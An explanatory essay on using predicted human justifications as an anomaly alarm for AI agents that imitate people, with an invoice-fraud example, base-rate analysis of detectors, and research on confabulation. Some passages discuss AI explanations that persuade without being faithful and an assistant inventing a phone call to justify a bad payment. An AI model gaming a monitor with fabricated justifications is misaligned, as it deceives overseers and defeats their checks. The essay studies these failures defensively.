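# Can an implausible explanation reveal anomalous behaviour in AI that predicts people?

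## The proposal to check predicted actions by their predicted reasons

A human-modeling agent is an AI system that chooses its actions by predicting what a particular person, or people in general, would do. In chess, it would estimate which move a given player would make and then make that move, whereas an ordinary chess program searches for the move most likely to win. In *Imitation-based agent*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2016) described the central loop of such a system as outputting the behaviour closest to what a reference human would do, and credited the idea to Paul Christiano. Both work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend.

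Copying people is appealing partly because nobody has a full written specification of what people value, but engineers do know how to train a system on examples of what people did. The design should also provide some safety, since a system that copies a careful person would rarely pursue a goal by means that no careful person would use. In a research agenda for advanced machine learning systems, Taylor et al. (2016) considered the general-purpose goal of doing whatever a trusted human would have done after some time to think. Much of machine learning already works by imitation. Christiano (2016) pointed out in *How common is imitation?* that translation systems copy human translators, and object recognition systems copy the people who labelled the pictures.

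Systems that model one person closely are newer. The Straits Times' *Sorry, I'm not available. Talk to my AI double* (2026) described how Jeremy Allaire, chief executive of the stablecoin company Circle, trained an AI agent on his interviews, public writing and internal company messages, then let it talk to his more than 1,000 employees. *Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction* (Shaikh, Teutschbein and colleagues, 2026) introduced LongNAP, a model that uses a record of someone's screenshots and clicks to predict what they will do next on the computer. A language model grader judged 17.1% of the predicted sequences to be well aligned with what the user then did. A predictor like LongNAP becomes a human-modeling agent once somebody lets it carry out the actions it predicts.

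### Confident predictions in unfamiliar cases

A case is out of distribution when it is unlike the cases a system was trained on, so the system's past accuracy is a poor guide to how it will perform. Taylor et al. retell an old parable in which the US army trained a neural network to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. The network did remarkably well, but researchers then noticed that the Soviet tanks had all been photographed on sunny days and the American tanks on cloudy ones. The network had learned to measure brightness. It would have misclassified a Soviet tank photographed on a cloudy day, and its output would not have marked the answer as a guess.

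Predictions about people go wrong in the same way when the setting changes. In *Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior*, Na, Zhu and colleagues (2026) wrote short profiles of how participants had behaved in economic experiments and gave them to a language model that simulated players in new experiments. On their scale, 0 is an uninformed guess and 100 is the match expected from a second sample of real people. In public-goods games, where players decide how much to pay into a shared pot, the model scored −1.0 with no profile and 65.5 with the best profile from earlier games of the same kind. With a profile based on real behaviour in a different family of games, in which players request sums of money under various bonus rules, it scored −68.0, much worse than with no profile.

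A language model's confidence in a predicted action can be almost as high when the prediction is wrong as when it is right. *Evaluating Token Probabilities as Confidence Estimators in Human Behavior Simulations* (Schwager, Münker and colleagues, 2026) tested this by having language models predict whether particular readers of a Luxembourgish news site would like or dislike particular comments. The larger of the two models was right 53.6% of the time, compared with 59.0% for a simple rule based on how often the reader had liked comments before. It assigned its choice an average probability of 0.75 when it was right and 0.72 when it was wrong. Further training on the task raised accuracy to 75.8% and widened the gap in average confidence, to 0.78 for right answers and 0.66 for wrong ones. These were small models on a single dataset, and the readers in the test came from the same site as the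 readers in the training data. Schwager and colleagues call reliable confidence on data from outside the training distribution the central open challenge in simulating human behaviour.

Wrong predictions of this sort also tend to look human. In *OPeRA*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025) recorded people shopping on Amazon and asked four language models of the time to predict each shopper's next action. The best model matched it exactly about 22% of the time. In 40 of the 902 test cases the shopper stopped, but two of the models never predicted stopping. They mostly predicted another click, which is normal for a shopper. Answers can also be typical but wrong in work on "digital twins", models meant to answer questionnaires as a specific individual would. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reports that models with low average error often stayed close to the population average and captured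 little about the person, so a reviewer looking for strange answers would find few.

Suppose an assistant handles invoices for a small firm by predicting what the office manager would do, having learned from three years of her emails and payments. In those years she always paid suppliers into the account printed on the invoice, which always matched the one in the firm's records. Two rules therefore fit her history equally well: pay the account on the invoice, or pay the account on file. Then a regular supplier sends an invoice with a new account number, and for the first time the two rules lead to different payments. The assistant proposes paying the new account.

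The proposed payment is the same whether or not the manager has already confirmed the change with the supplier. If she has, she would make it. If she has not, she would call to check before paying, because a changed account number is a familiar sign of fraud. The assistant's proposal is then an anomalous action, meaning one that the modeled person would not take in that situation.

### Christiano's proposal

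Christiano suggested training such a system to predict people's reasons as well as their actions. His essay *Imitation and justification*, on the explanatory website Arbital, uses the board game Go as an example. An AI can observe human games, learn to predict the moves, and play by sampling from its predictions of what a human would do. In Christiano's version, the human also justifies each move, perhaps by pointing out that a group of stones is dead (the opponent is bound to capture it) or that a stone is a ladder breaker. The AI trains on the moves and justifications together. On its turn, it produces both and then discards the justification.

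The ladder breaker shows why he expects this to speed up learning. A ladder is a chase across the board, and a ladder breaker is a stone in its path that lets the chased stones escape. Its value is hard to infer from games in which nobody plays out a ladder, but one sentence of commentary can explain it. Human beginners learn from teachers' commentary in a similar way. Justifications also help people correct the AI. If it plays badly because it has mistaken a living group for a dead one, the mistake may appear in its justification, where a person can find and correct it.

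Justifications have a further benefit if successful imitation is defined as fooling an evaluator. Christiano considers a set-up in which an evaluator sees some behaviour and tries to tell whether it came from the human or the AI, while the AI trains to fool the evaluator. The quality of the result then depends heavily on the evaluator. Taylor et al., discussing the same kind of training for a system that answers questions, observe that an evaluator that understands grammar but not content will only teach the system to write grammatical sentences. Similarly, an evaluator that sees a long and peculiar series of steps may be unable to tell whether a clever human had some purpose in mind, and so cannot safely give it a low score. Christiano argues that an evaluator that also sees the reasons can reliably give a low score to complex actions that serve none of the goals the human would claim to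 have. He expects this to make blatantly inhuman behaviour less likely.

He also sketches a way to keep collecting training examples after the system is in use. With small probability, the AI outputs an action and a justification without carrying out the action, the human supplies an action and a justification for the same situation, and the evaluator tries to tell the two apart. In a more elaborate version with two players, Alice proposes an action and justifies it, Bob attacks the justification, and the evaluator reads the whole exchange before deciding which of them, if either, is human.

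Following this recipe outside board games requires records of actions with people's reasons attached, and such records are scarce. Wang and colleagues came close to producing them with a browser plug-in that interrupted shoppers at random, with an 8% chance at certain kinds of action, and asked them to explain what they had just done. They collected 604 reasons alongside 28,904 recorded actions. *Customer-R1* (2025), which trains a model to give a rationale with every predicted shopping action, uses a filtered version of that data with only 207 human reasons for 5,856 actions. To fill the gaps, its developers showed another language model the action and had it write a rationale. For *SIMA 2* (2025), an agent that plays video games, players described their recorded play afterwards.

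### Using the justification as an alarm

Christiano's essay is mainly about training. In his procedure, the justification is no longer needed by the time the AI acts, so the AI can discard it. In the two-player version, Bob likewise does nothing during normal operation. Keeping the justification and blocking the action if the justification is poor goes beyond this procedure.

Checking every action as the AI takes it would at least include the actions that go wrong. The evaluator influences the AI through the cases that come up in training, but out-of-distribution failures happen outside those cases. Occasionally sampling actions during use would narrow this gap, but a sample of one action in a thousand would very probably miss a single strange payment.

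Shengran Hu and Clune (2023), in *Thought Cloning*, tried a related check in a simple grid world. They trained agents on actions paired with written thoughts, then halted an agent whenever its thoughts included a plan to do something on a forbidden list, such as picking up a ball. This prevented almost all of the forbidden behaviour. They produced the training thoughts by translating the internal states of a hand-coded solver into English, so these thoughts accurately described the solver's plan. The check looked only for stated intentions and did not assess whether the reasons were good. Hu and Clune warn that agents trained on real human thinking could learn to offer false but persuasive rationalizations.

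The proposed alarm would check the predicted justification, which is the reason the human-modeling agent predicts the person would give for the action it proposes. A judge, either a person or another model, rates how plausible that reason is. If the rating is low, the system holds the action and asks someone.

In the office example, suppose the assistant justifies its proposed payment by writing, "They wrote last week to say they were changing banks. I rang the number we already had for them and their accounts clerk read the new details back to me." A judge who knows how the manager works would be reassured. Suppose it instead writes, "The invoice has a new account number on it and it's due today, so I paid it there." The due date is a reason to pay promptly, but it doesn't make the new account number trustworthy. A judge who knows that the manager confirms such changes by phone would not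 expect her to give this justification, so the payment should wait until the manager has seen it.

This is a form of anomaly detection, which means flagging cases that depart from the normal pattern so that someone can look at them before harm is done. The simplest detector for the invoice problem would flag every payment to an unfamiliar account. It would catch the bad payment, but it would also hold up payments to every supplier who really had changed banks. Each of those would be a false alarm, an ordinary action flagged as anomalous. The hope is that the justification check could let the confirmed payment through and stop the other one, even though the payments themselves look the same.

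Christiano later worked on another kind of anomaly detection, which uses "explanation" in a different sense. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes finding the normal reason for a regularity in a model's behaviour, then testing whether that reason still applies to a new input. The reason there is a mechanism inside the model. In the invoice case, it is a sentence the manager might say, which can be plausible without being a faithful account of what produced the action.

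### The five premises

For an implausible predicted justification to count as a warning, five things have to hold, at least most of the time:

1. People can usually give a plausible reason for their ordinary actions.
2. Anomalous actions usually lack one.
3. The model predicts the reason the person would give.
4. It does not merely compose a defence of the action.
5. The judge can tell a good reason from a poor one.

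The first two premises are about actions and the reasons available for them, and don't involve AI. Premise 1 is that the manager, if asked, could nearly always give a decent reason for each of the hundreds of small things she does in a week. When she couldn't, the check raises a false alarm, and an office that gets twenty false alarms a day will soon turn the check off. Premise 2 is that payments she would never make are usually hard to justify convincingly to someone who knows the situation. If good-sounding reasons were just as easy to find for those payments, a plausible justification would reassure the judge about payments it ought to stop.

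Premises 3 and 4 both concern the model and are easy to confuse. Premise 3 is that what the assistant writes beside the payment should match what the manager would say if asked about it, even if her answer would be weak or she would have none. Premise 4 rules out one way this could fail, in which the assistant settles on the payment and then writes the best case it can for it. For example, it might justify a bad payment with a story about a phone call that nobody made. That explanation might sound exactly like the manager without predicting what she would say.

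Premise 5 concerns the judge who reads the result. The judge must know enough about the office to see that a due date is not evidence that an account number is correct. The judge must also keep noticing this when tired, even if the sentence is fluent and the previous forty were fine.

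## When plausibility tells us something about an action

The judge in the office example rates only how convincing the assistant's sentence is as a reason for the payment. People easily confuse this with three other properties, which the alarm doesn't measure.

### Plausible, faithful, true and morally justified

An explanation is plausible if a judge who knows the situation finds it convincing as a reason for the action, whether or not it is true. It is faithful if it correctly describes what produced the action or output. It is true if the facts it states are correct, even if they had nothing to do with why the person acted. It is morally justified if the reasons it gives make the action right.

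Suppose the office manager pays a supplier early and explains that the supplier was short of cash. This is true, and her colleagues find it convincing. But she would have paid early anyway, because she was about to go on holiday and wanted to clear her desk. Her explanation is unfaithful, though she may well believe it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) draws a related distinction between normative reasons, which count in favour of an action, and motivating reasons, which a person acts on. One of its examples is a corrupt Chancellor who introduces a tax on sugary drinks because it will benefit her husband's low-sugar drinks company. If she told Parliament that the tax would reduce child obesity, she would be giving a good and probably true reason for it, but not the reason she acted on.

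Shakespeare's Othello kills Desdemona because he believes that she has been unfaithful. He would give that reason sincerely, and it did motivate him, but it is false and would not have justified killing her even if it had been true. The encyclopedia uses the case to introduce a third kind of reason, the explanatory reason. Desdemona's infidelity cannot explain the murder because it never happened, but Othello's belief in it can. An accurate account of a mistaken action often has to mention what the person believed.

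A person can also have two reasons for an action and act on only one of them. Someone might vacuum early in the morning knowing both that there will be no time later and that the noise will annoy an inconsiderate neighbour. Such cases are central to Donald Davidson's 1963 argument that the reasons people act on cause their actions. Both reasons for vacuuming are true and a judge could find either one plausible, so hearing one of them would not show which one the person acted on.

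A machine's explanation can also be faithful without being plausible. If the tank-spotting network in the old parable could have captioned its answers, a faithful caption for a Soviet tank on a cloudy day would have read "American, because the picture is dark". The caption correctly describes how the network reached a wrong answer, but nobody who knew about tanks would accept that explanation.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes the opposite case, a convincing but unfaithful explanation of a correct answer. Researchers traced the computation inside the language model Claude as it added 36 and 59. One path estimated the total while another worked out the last digit exactly, and together they gave 95. When asked how it had reached the answer, Claude described the school method of carrying the 1. Its written steps for the square root of 0.64, however,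 did match the computation the researchers found. Both explanations read like sound arithmetic, so a reader without access to the model's internals could not tell which was faithful.

### The case against aiming for plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, argued that AI developers should not aim to make their systems' explanations plausible. In one of their invented examples, a two-part system has to decide whether a film review is positive or negative: "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." The first part selects some of the review's words, and the second uses only those words to decide. The system then shows the selected words to the user as its explanation.

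Suppose developers have trained the selecting part to pick the sort of words that people pick, and "Iran" is more strongly associated with negative reviews than "disappointed" is. The selecting part can classify the review as negative because of "Iran" and then pass on only "disappointed", which reliably leads the deciding part to the same verdict. Changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" would make the verdict positive, but the user sees only what looks like an innocent mistake about the word "disappointed". The explanation still meets the usual standard of faithfulness for systems of this kind, because the deciding part received no other words.

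Jacovi and Goldberg's general argument starts from the purposes of explanation. People explain things to teach, to let others check their understanding, to assign blame, and sometimes to persuade, which serves the person explaining. Someone relying on a model's decision wants to understand how the model reached it and gains nothing from being persuaded to accept it, particularly when it is wrong. A system designed to give plausible explanations therefore serves a goal that its user does not share, and when its decision is wrong, Jacovi and Goldberg compare its explanation to a lie. They would rather the system present its steps in a form the user can follow and let the user judge whether those steps are plausible. When the explanation consists of highlighted words, they propose that the model first make its decision from the full text, then select supporting words and check that those words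 alone lead to the same decision. The user can then read the words as evidence for a decision already made.

Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, also warned that the demand for user-friendly explanations may make language models' explanations less faithful. But Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2024), in *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, compared six versions of Google's Gemma 2 model and found that those with more plausible explanations also tended to score higher on their measure of faithfulness. They urge caution because the sample was small. Even if models with more plausible explanations tend to be more faithful, a single explanation can still be plausible but unfaithful, like Claude's account of its addition.

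Much of this argument doesn't apply to the proposed alarm, which flags reasons that a judge finds unconvincing. It does count against training the assistant to earn higher ratings from that judge, because the assistant would learn to write more convincing explanations for bad payments as well as good ones. Christiano's two-player version, where Bob attacks Alice's justification, already creates some of this pressure to persuade. The Arbital essay points out that if the human usually wins these arguments, the evaluator can come to treat winning as a sign of being human, and the AI will then try to win too.

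*From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, July 2026), a position paper that reports no experiments, discusses the explanations that language models give for their own outputs. It describes them as highly plausible but questionably faithful, partly because a model writes its explanation by the same process as its answer, with no separate record of how it reached that answer. Herrewijnen and colleagues still think such explanations can be useful if people treat them as arguments to weigh when making a decision.

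Two of their complaints about how researchers measure plausibility also apply to the alarm. First, researchers often ignore the rater's expertise, but technical language may impress a layperson when a doctor would spot the flawed reasoning. The alarm's judge therefore has to know the office. Second, some studies score an explanation by its similarity to a single human one, although people explain the same decision in different ways. A judge who expected one stock answer would reject good but unusual reasons and raise false alarms.

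Herrewijnen and colleagues also maintain that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. The alarm would act on explanations that nobody has shown to be faithful, but the danger depends on how it uses them. Holding a payment because the reason sounds poor causes some delay, but releasing one because the reason sounds good is riskier, since the assistant may have made up the phone call. Before releasing a large payment, the judge should check whether the stated facts are true, in this case by looking for the call in the phone log.

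### Genuine reasons and ordinary actions

Whether a reason is genuine is a separate question from whether the action is ordinary. Someone confabulates when they sincerely give a reason that did not produce the action. The alarm only needs to detect anomalous actions, not confabulated reasons.

A manager might confabulate a reason for an ordinary action, such as ordering printer toner on the first Monday of every month out of habit. When asked why, she says the printer was running low, although she hasn't checked it. An assistant that predicts both the order and this answer has predicted her correctly. The judge finds the answer plausible, and the order goes through harmlessly. Even constant confabulation wouldn't interfere with the alarm as long as her invented reasons sounded sensible to people who know the office.

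An action can also be anomalous when the reason given for it is sincere. The assistant that gave the due date as its reason for paying the new account may have described exactly how it decided to pay, because it had learned to pay whatever account is on the invoice. The manager would still have phoned before paying, but a detector that checked only whether the reason was genuine would approve the payment.

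An action can be wrong without being anomalous. The alarm is meant to catch departures from what a person would do, so it doesn't protect against that person's ordinary faults. If the manager always pays small suppliers late because they rarely complain, an assistant that models her well will propose paying them late and predict that reason. The judge, who knows her, will find it entirely believable. An assistant modeled on the corrupt Chancellor would likewise propose the sugar tax and offer the argument about child obesity.

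Confabulation would matter to the alarm if people could invent equally convincing reasons for actions they would never take. There is some reason to worry about this, since people in choice blindness experiments have defended choices they did not make. But the alarm depends on how plausible such reasons sound compared with the reasons people give for ordinary actions. Researchers can make that comparison without determining which reasons are genuine.

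### How much a low rating should count

The value of a low plausibility rating depends on how often anomalous actions receive one and how often ordinary actions do. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, combines these rates as follows:

Posterior odds of an anomaly = prior odds × P(low plausibility | anomalous) / P(low plausibility | ordinary)

The odds of an anomaly are the probability that the action is anomalous divided by the probability that it is ordinary. Prior odds are the odds before anyone rates the justification, and posterior odds are the odds after a low rating. The vertical bar means "given that the action is". The formula comes from writing Bayes' theorem once for anomalous actions and once for ordinary ones, then dividing the first by the second. The overall probability of a low rating is the denominator in both, so it cancels.

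The fraction at the end is the likelihood ratio. *The likelihood ratio and its graphical representation* (Habibzadeh and Habibzadeh, 2019) explains that, in medicine, this ratio indicates how many times more likely a test result is in people who have a disease than in people who don't. A ratio of 1 would make the alarm useless, because low ratings would be equally common for both kinds of action. The ratio is high if the five premises behind the alarm hold. The formula has no term for whether the reason is true or faithful. Training the assistant to please the judge would weaken the alarm by making low ratings rarer among anomalous actions.

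Suppose that 10 of 10,000 actions are anomalous, that the judge gives a low rating to 70% of the anomalous actions and 5% of the ordinary ones, and that every low rating produces a flag. These made-up figures describe a fairly good detector, with a likelihood ratio of 14. The prior odds that an action is anomalous are 10 to 9,990, or 1 to 999. After a low rating, they rise to 14 to 999, or roughly 1 to 71.

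In 10,000 actions, the alarm catches 7 of the 10 anomalies. It also flags about 500 (5%) of the 9,990 ordinary actions, so only about 1.4% of its flags are correct. If the assistant takes 200 actions a day, the office gets about ten false alarms a day and one correct one about every seven working days.

The ratings are still informative. A low rating makes an anomaly about fourteen times more probable, and a passing one lowers the chance from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 3,200. But ordinary actions are so numerous that even the small fraction of them with low ratings far outnumber the anomalies caught.

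Computer security has the same problem. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a small computer installation that logs a million records a day, of which about twenty come from intrusions. If a detector caught every intrusion but also flagged 1 in 1,000 harmless records, only about 2% of its alarms would be correct. If it flagged only 1 in 100,000 harmless records, about 66% would be correct, and still 58% if it caught only 70% of intrusions. Axelsson concluded that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor for such systems.

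The same is true of the office example. Catching all ten anomalies would raise the share of flags that are correct only from 1.4% to about 2%. Cutting false alarms from 5% of ordinary actions to 0.5% would instead raise it to about 12%.

A detector with a good test score can still produce mostly false alerts when the thing it detects is rare. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) examined systems meant to detect when an attacker has taken control of an AI agent. One detector ranked a hijacked run above a run with no successful attack about 88% of the time. When 2% of runs were hijacked and the detector's threshold was set to catch 80% of them, it produced 12.2 false alerts for every true one. If 0.1% of runs were hijacked, the same rate as in the office example, 0.4% of its alerts would be correct. In the main comparison, only a simple detector based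 on word frequencies got more than half of its alerts right at the 2% rate.

Flags can look more reliable in a test set full of failures than they would be in deployment. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), a study of agents that fail at their tasks, between 97% and 99% of flags were correct, but 87% of the runs in the test had failed. No real deployment has a failure rate that high, and at realistic rates most of the flags would be false alarms.

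### Commoner anomalies and cheaper flags

The same judge looks much better when anomalies are more common:

| Anomalous actions in 10,000 | Caught | False alarms | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | about 500 | 1.4% |
| 100 | 70 | 495 | 12% |
| 1,000 | 700 | 450 | 61% |

If the likelihood ratio is 14 and about one action in fifteen is anomalous, half the flags are correct. Medical tests often work in this range. In Habibzadeh and Habibzadeh's example, a blood sugar test flags 60% of people with diabetes and 5% of people without it, and a positive result raises the probability of diabetes from 10% to 57%. *AI-Assisted ECG diagnostics* considers a weaker test for an irregular heart rhythm, which flags 79% of people with the condition and 20.5% of people without it, a likelihood ratio of about 4. In a group where 8.4% had the condition, about three in four positive results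 would be false.

An office could raise the proportion of anomalies among the actions it checks by running the check only where anomalies are likely. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 actions are payments to unfamiliar accounts, and 8 of the 10 anomalies are among them. At the same rates as before, the check would catch five or six of those eight and raise about five false alarms, so slightly more than half of its flags would be correct. It would miss the other two anomalies because they are not among the payments it examines.

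This assumes that the false alarm rate stays at 5%, which is optimistic. Payments to unfamiliar accounts are unusual even when they are legitimate, and the judge may find the reasons for them harder to assess. The detector of hijacked agents had this trouble, flagging 11.8% of plainly harmless runs but 38.7% of harmless runs chosen to be hard to tell from attacks. If the false alarm rate in the office tripled to 15% for unfamiliar accounts, about 29% of the flags would be correct, which is still far better than 1.4%.

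The alarm's usefulness also depends on what happens after a flag. If each flag cancelled the action, the original alarm would cancel about 500 legitimate actions to prevent 7 bad ones, and the firm would soon anger its suppliers. If each flag only sent the manager a question, she would answer about 72 questions for each anomaly caught. At a minute each, that would take a little over an hour of her time, which would usually cost the firm much less than a payment to a fraudster.

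The calculation assumes that she reads each question. Axelsson expected security staff who saw mostly false alarms to learn to ignore all alarms, and he mentions the old advice to get past an alarm system during the day, when its guards are used to false alarms. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue" among users of its coding agent, which by default asks permission before it runs commands or changes files. After many requests, users stop paying close attention to what they approve.

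According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users approve 97% of these requests. Anthropic takes this as a sign that review can become habitual, but acknowledges that most of the requests are probably for safe, routine commands. A high approval rate on its own is weak evidence of carelessness. In the office example, a manager who considered every flag and never made a mistake would approve 98.6% of them. To find out whether she was still paying attention, someone would have to slip in a few payments she should refuse.

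A judge who gives graded ratings can reduce the number of questions by flagging only the worst reasons. In the diabetes example, a blood sugar level of 98 or more has a likelihood ratio of 12, while a level between 93 and 98 has a ratio of only 1.17, which is almost no help in telling whether the person is ill. A slightly weak reason for a payment may be equally uninformative. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* recommends setting the threshold by the number of alerts that the people receiving them can handle. If the manager can properly consider two questions a day, the office should flag only the worst two reasons a day, though it will then miss some of the seven bad payments that the looser threshold would have caught.

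## How people produce reasons after acting

The false alarms in the office example come from ordinary actions for which the manager would give a poor reason. How common these are depends on how people explain their actions when asked. They often give a post-hoc reason, one put together after the action, which may be true or confabulated. Research on such reasons is relevant to two of the alarm's premises: that people can usually give a plausible reason for an ordinary action, and that anomalous actions usually lack one.

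### Explaining a choice by its likely causes

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment presented as a consumer survey, in which 52 passers-by said which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical. People chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, but nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice. When the interviewer asked whether position might have had an effect, nearly everyone denied it.

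In another of their experiments, 81 students memorised a list of word pairs and then did a word association task. The researchers had chosen some of the pairs to prompt particular answers. For example, they expected "ocean-moon" to make students more likely to say "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. On average the prompts doubled the frequency of the expected answers, from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall the pairs, but they almost never gave the pairs as a reason for their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, that their mothers used it, or that they liked the box.

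Some of the students' explanations may have been right. If 10% of students give an answer without a prompt and 20% give it with one, about half of the prompted students who gave it would have done so anyway, perhaps because of what their mothers bought. Nisbett and Wilson accept that participants may often have been right that something else mattered more. They also admit that they chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own guesses about what would influence people were no better than the participants'.

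Nisbett and Wilson propose that people who are asked why they did something usually judge what would plausibly cause such a response, using theories shared within their culture, rather than remember how they decided. Someone asked why she enjoyed a party may ask herself why people enjoy parties, quickly check that her worst enemies weren't there, and conclude that it was the company. This gives the right answer when the plausible cause was also the real one. Nisbett and Wilson therefore expect people to be accurate where a culture or trade has clear rules, as when a mechanic explains how he decided that a car had ignition trouble.

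Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this account by comparing people who made a judgment with observers who had only a summary of the facts. Women read a long file on an applicant for a counselling job. The researchers varied five factors, including whether the applicant was attractive, had superb academic credentials or had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. The readers rated how intelligent, sympathetic and flexible she was and how much they liked her, then said how each factor had affected each rating. The observers predicted what effect such factors would have.

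For intelligence, the readers' accounts correlated 0.94 with the real effects, and the observers' predictions correlated 0.98. For the other three ratings, the readers' correlations were −0.31, 0.14 and 0.11, and the observers did about equally badly. The two groups agreed with each other on all four ratings, with correlations between 0.77 and 0.99. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that both were applying the same theories. However, each correlation compares group averages for only five factors, so the ones near zero are very imprecise.

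This account supports the alarm when actions are ordinary, because people who explain themselves by naming likely causes will nearly always give a sensible explanation, even when they are wrong about why they acted. It supports the alarm less when actions are anomalous, because any anomalous action that looks normal from outside will also have a likely cause, such as the due date in the office example. The second premise would then hold only for a judge who knew the manager's habits well.

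In a few of the experiments, people also explained something unusual. In one, participants took a placebo that they believed would cause palpitations and trembling, then received increasingly strong electric shocks. Because they could blame the pill for their symptoms, they tolerated four times as much current as people who could blame only the shocks. When asked why he had taken more than average, a typical participant said he didn't really know, then suggested that he had got used to shocks by building radios when he was 13 or 14. In another study, people who had agreed to eat a grasshopper explained that it was no big deal. Most judges would probably find these answers weaker than the ones about Tide. But the researchers reported them only as typical answers and didn't include ratings of how convincing they were, so the answers support the second premise only very slightly.

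### Split-brain patients

More dramatic evidence comes from patients whose surgeons treated severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that connects the brain's hemispheres. Each hemisphere receives input from the opposite side of the visual field and controls the opposite hand, but the left usually controls speech. Researchers can therefore prompt an action through the right hemisphere and get an explanation of it from the left.

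*Divergent hemispheric reasoning strategies* retells the best-known of these cases, which the neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga popularised. Experimenters showed a chicken claw to a patient's left hemisphere and a snow scene to his right, then asked him to point to related pictures. His right hand chose a chicken and his left hand a shovel. When they asked why, he replied that it was simple: the claw went with the chicken, and you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. The left hemisphere, which gave this answer, had not received the snow scene.

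The shovel was a sensible choice for someone who had seen the picture of snow, so the action was ordinary and only the reason was confabulated. A judge who knew only about the picture of the claw would have accepted the reason, and one who knew about both pictures would have wondered why he hadn't mentioned the snow. The case shows how quickly a person can connect an action with whatever else he knows. It doesn't show that he could have done so for any action, since a shovel is fairly easy to connect with chickens and something like a violin would have been harder.

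Some patients don't find a connection. *Split-Brain*, a review of this research, describes a patient known as Joe who drew a cowboy hat with his left hand after the word "Texas" appeared on the left side of his visual field. His spoken comments showed no insight into why he had drawn it. Both cases involve people with very unusual brains, so they provide little evidence of how often other people explain their actions this way.

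### Why people explain themselves

Gazzaniga attributed the answer about the chicken shed to an "interpreter" in the left hemisphere, which makes sense of what the person does. Other theories apply a similar idea to everyone. The psychologist Daryl Bem argued in the 1960s that people partly infer their own attitudes by watching their own behaviour, much as an outsider would. The philosopher Peter Carruthers, in *The Opacity of Mind* (2011), argued that people learn about their own thoughts by applying to themselves the ability they use to understand others. They have more evidence than an outsider, including their feelings, mental images and what they were paying attention to. If this is right, a person will struggle to explain an action when neither the situation nor this private evidence suggests a reason for it.

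In *The Enigma of Reason* (2017), Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argued that people produce reasons mainly to justify themselves and persuade others, and judge other people's reasons to decide whom to trust and what to believe. It makes sense for a speaker with these aims to start with the first reason that might do, because a dissatisfied listener will object and the speaker can then try harder. Mercier and Sperber therefore expected people to scrutinise their own reasons less than other people's.

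In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (2016), Emmanuel Trouche and colleagues, including Mercier, asked participants to solve reasoning problems and give arguments for their answers. Participants then assessed arguments that supposedly came from other people, but one was secretly their own. More than half of those who didn't notice rejected it, and they were more likely to reject it if it was invalid.

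People can spot a bad argument when they believe somebody else produced it, which is encouraging because the judge is in that position. But the alarm relies on a single predicted reason that nobody challenges. If the manager's first answer to "why did you do that?" is usually a lazy one, an accurate prediction of it will often look poor, even when she could have given a much better answer if questioned further. An office could reduce these false alarms by having the assistant also predict her reply to an objection, but this would give the assistant a second chance to make a bad payment sound good.

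Fiery Cushman, a psychologist, proposed a more optimistic account in *Rationalization is Rational* (2020). Much of what people do comes from habits, instincts and social norms, without any weighing of pros and cons. After acting, a person works out which beliefs and desires would have made the action reasonable, and then adopts them. Cushman calls the result a useful fiction. The person didn't reason that way, but habits and norms often carry information about what works, and rationalization puts this information into a form the person can use in later decisions.

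Suppose the manager adds up one supplier's invoices twice, a habit she formed years ago after the supplier made several mistakes that she no longer remembers. If asked why, she might say that this supplier's totals can't be trusted. She has only just thought of this reason, but it is probably true, because the supplier's mistakes gave her the habit. Her other ordinary actions would tend to have good reasons available too, because experience shaped them in a similar way. No such experience led to the assistant's payment to the new account, since the manager never paid an account that differed from the one on file. Cushman's theory therefore gives some support to both premises, at least where a person's habits have had time to adjust to the job. However, it also implies that someone who has acted badly on impulse will look for beliefs that make the impulse seem reasonable.

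### How much people know about their own choices

Many psychologists and philosophers think that Nisbett and Wilson underestimated people's knowledge of themselves. Adair and Spinner (1981), in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, argued that similarity between the answers of people who act and people who observe is a confounded test of self-knowledge, because two people can give the same answer for different reasons. The readers of the job file might have remembered what impressed them about the applicant's intelligence, while the observers guessed it. Adair and Spinner also thought that participants might have been responding to cues about what the experimenters expected.

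In 1980 the psychologist Peter White published what he called a refutation of Nisbett and Wilson, arguing that people report more accurately when they remember the events of the process. *A constructive replication of White's alleged refutation of Nisbett and Wilson* (1987) reanalysed his data and found no evidence for this. By then White had concluded that the original proposal was untestable, because nobody could establish how much introspection had contributed to a given report or assume that more introspection would make it more accurate (quoted in Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2006, *How something can be said about telling more than we can know*). He expected further refinements of the test to be "an empty methodological exercise".

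K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon took up the more tractable question of when people's reports are accurate. In *Protocol Analysis* (1984), they argued that people can reliably report what they are attending to during a task, either by thinking aloud or by recalling it straight afterwards. Asking for reasons is riskier because the question may be about something the person never attended to, such as the position of some stockings on a table. The person can then answer only by inference. Nisbett and Wilson often asked questions of this kind.

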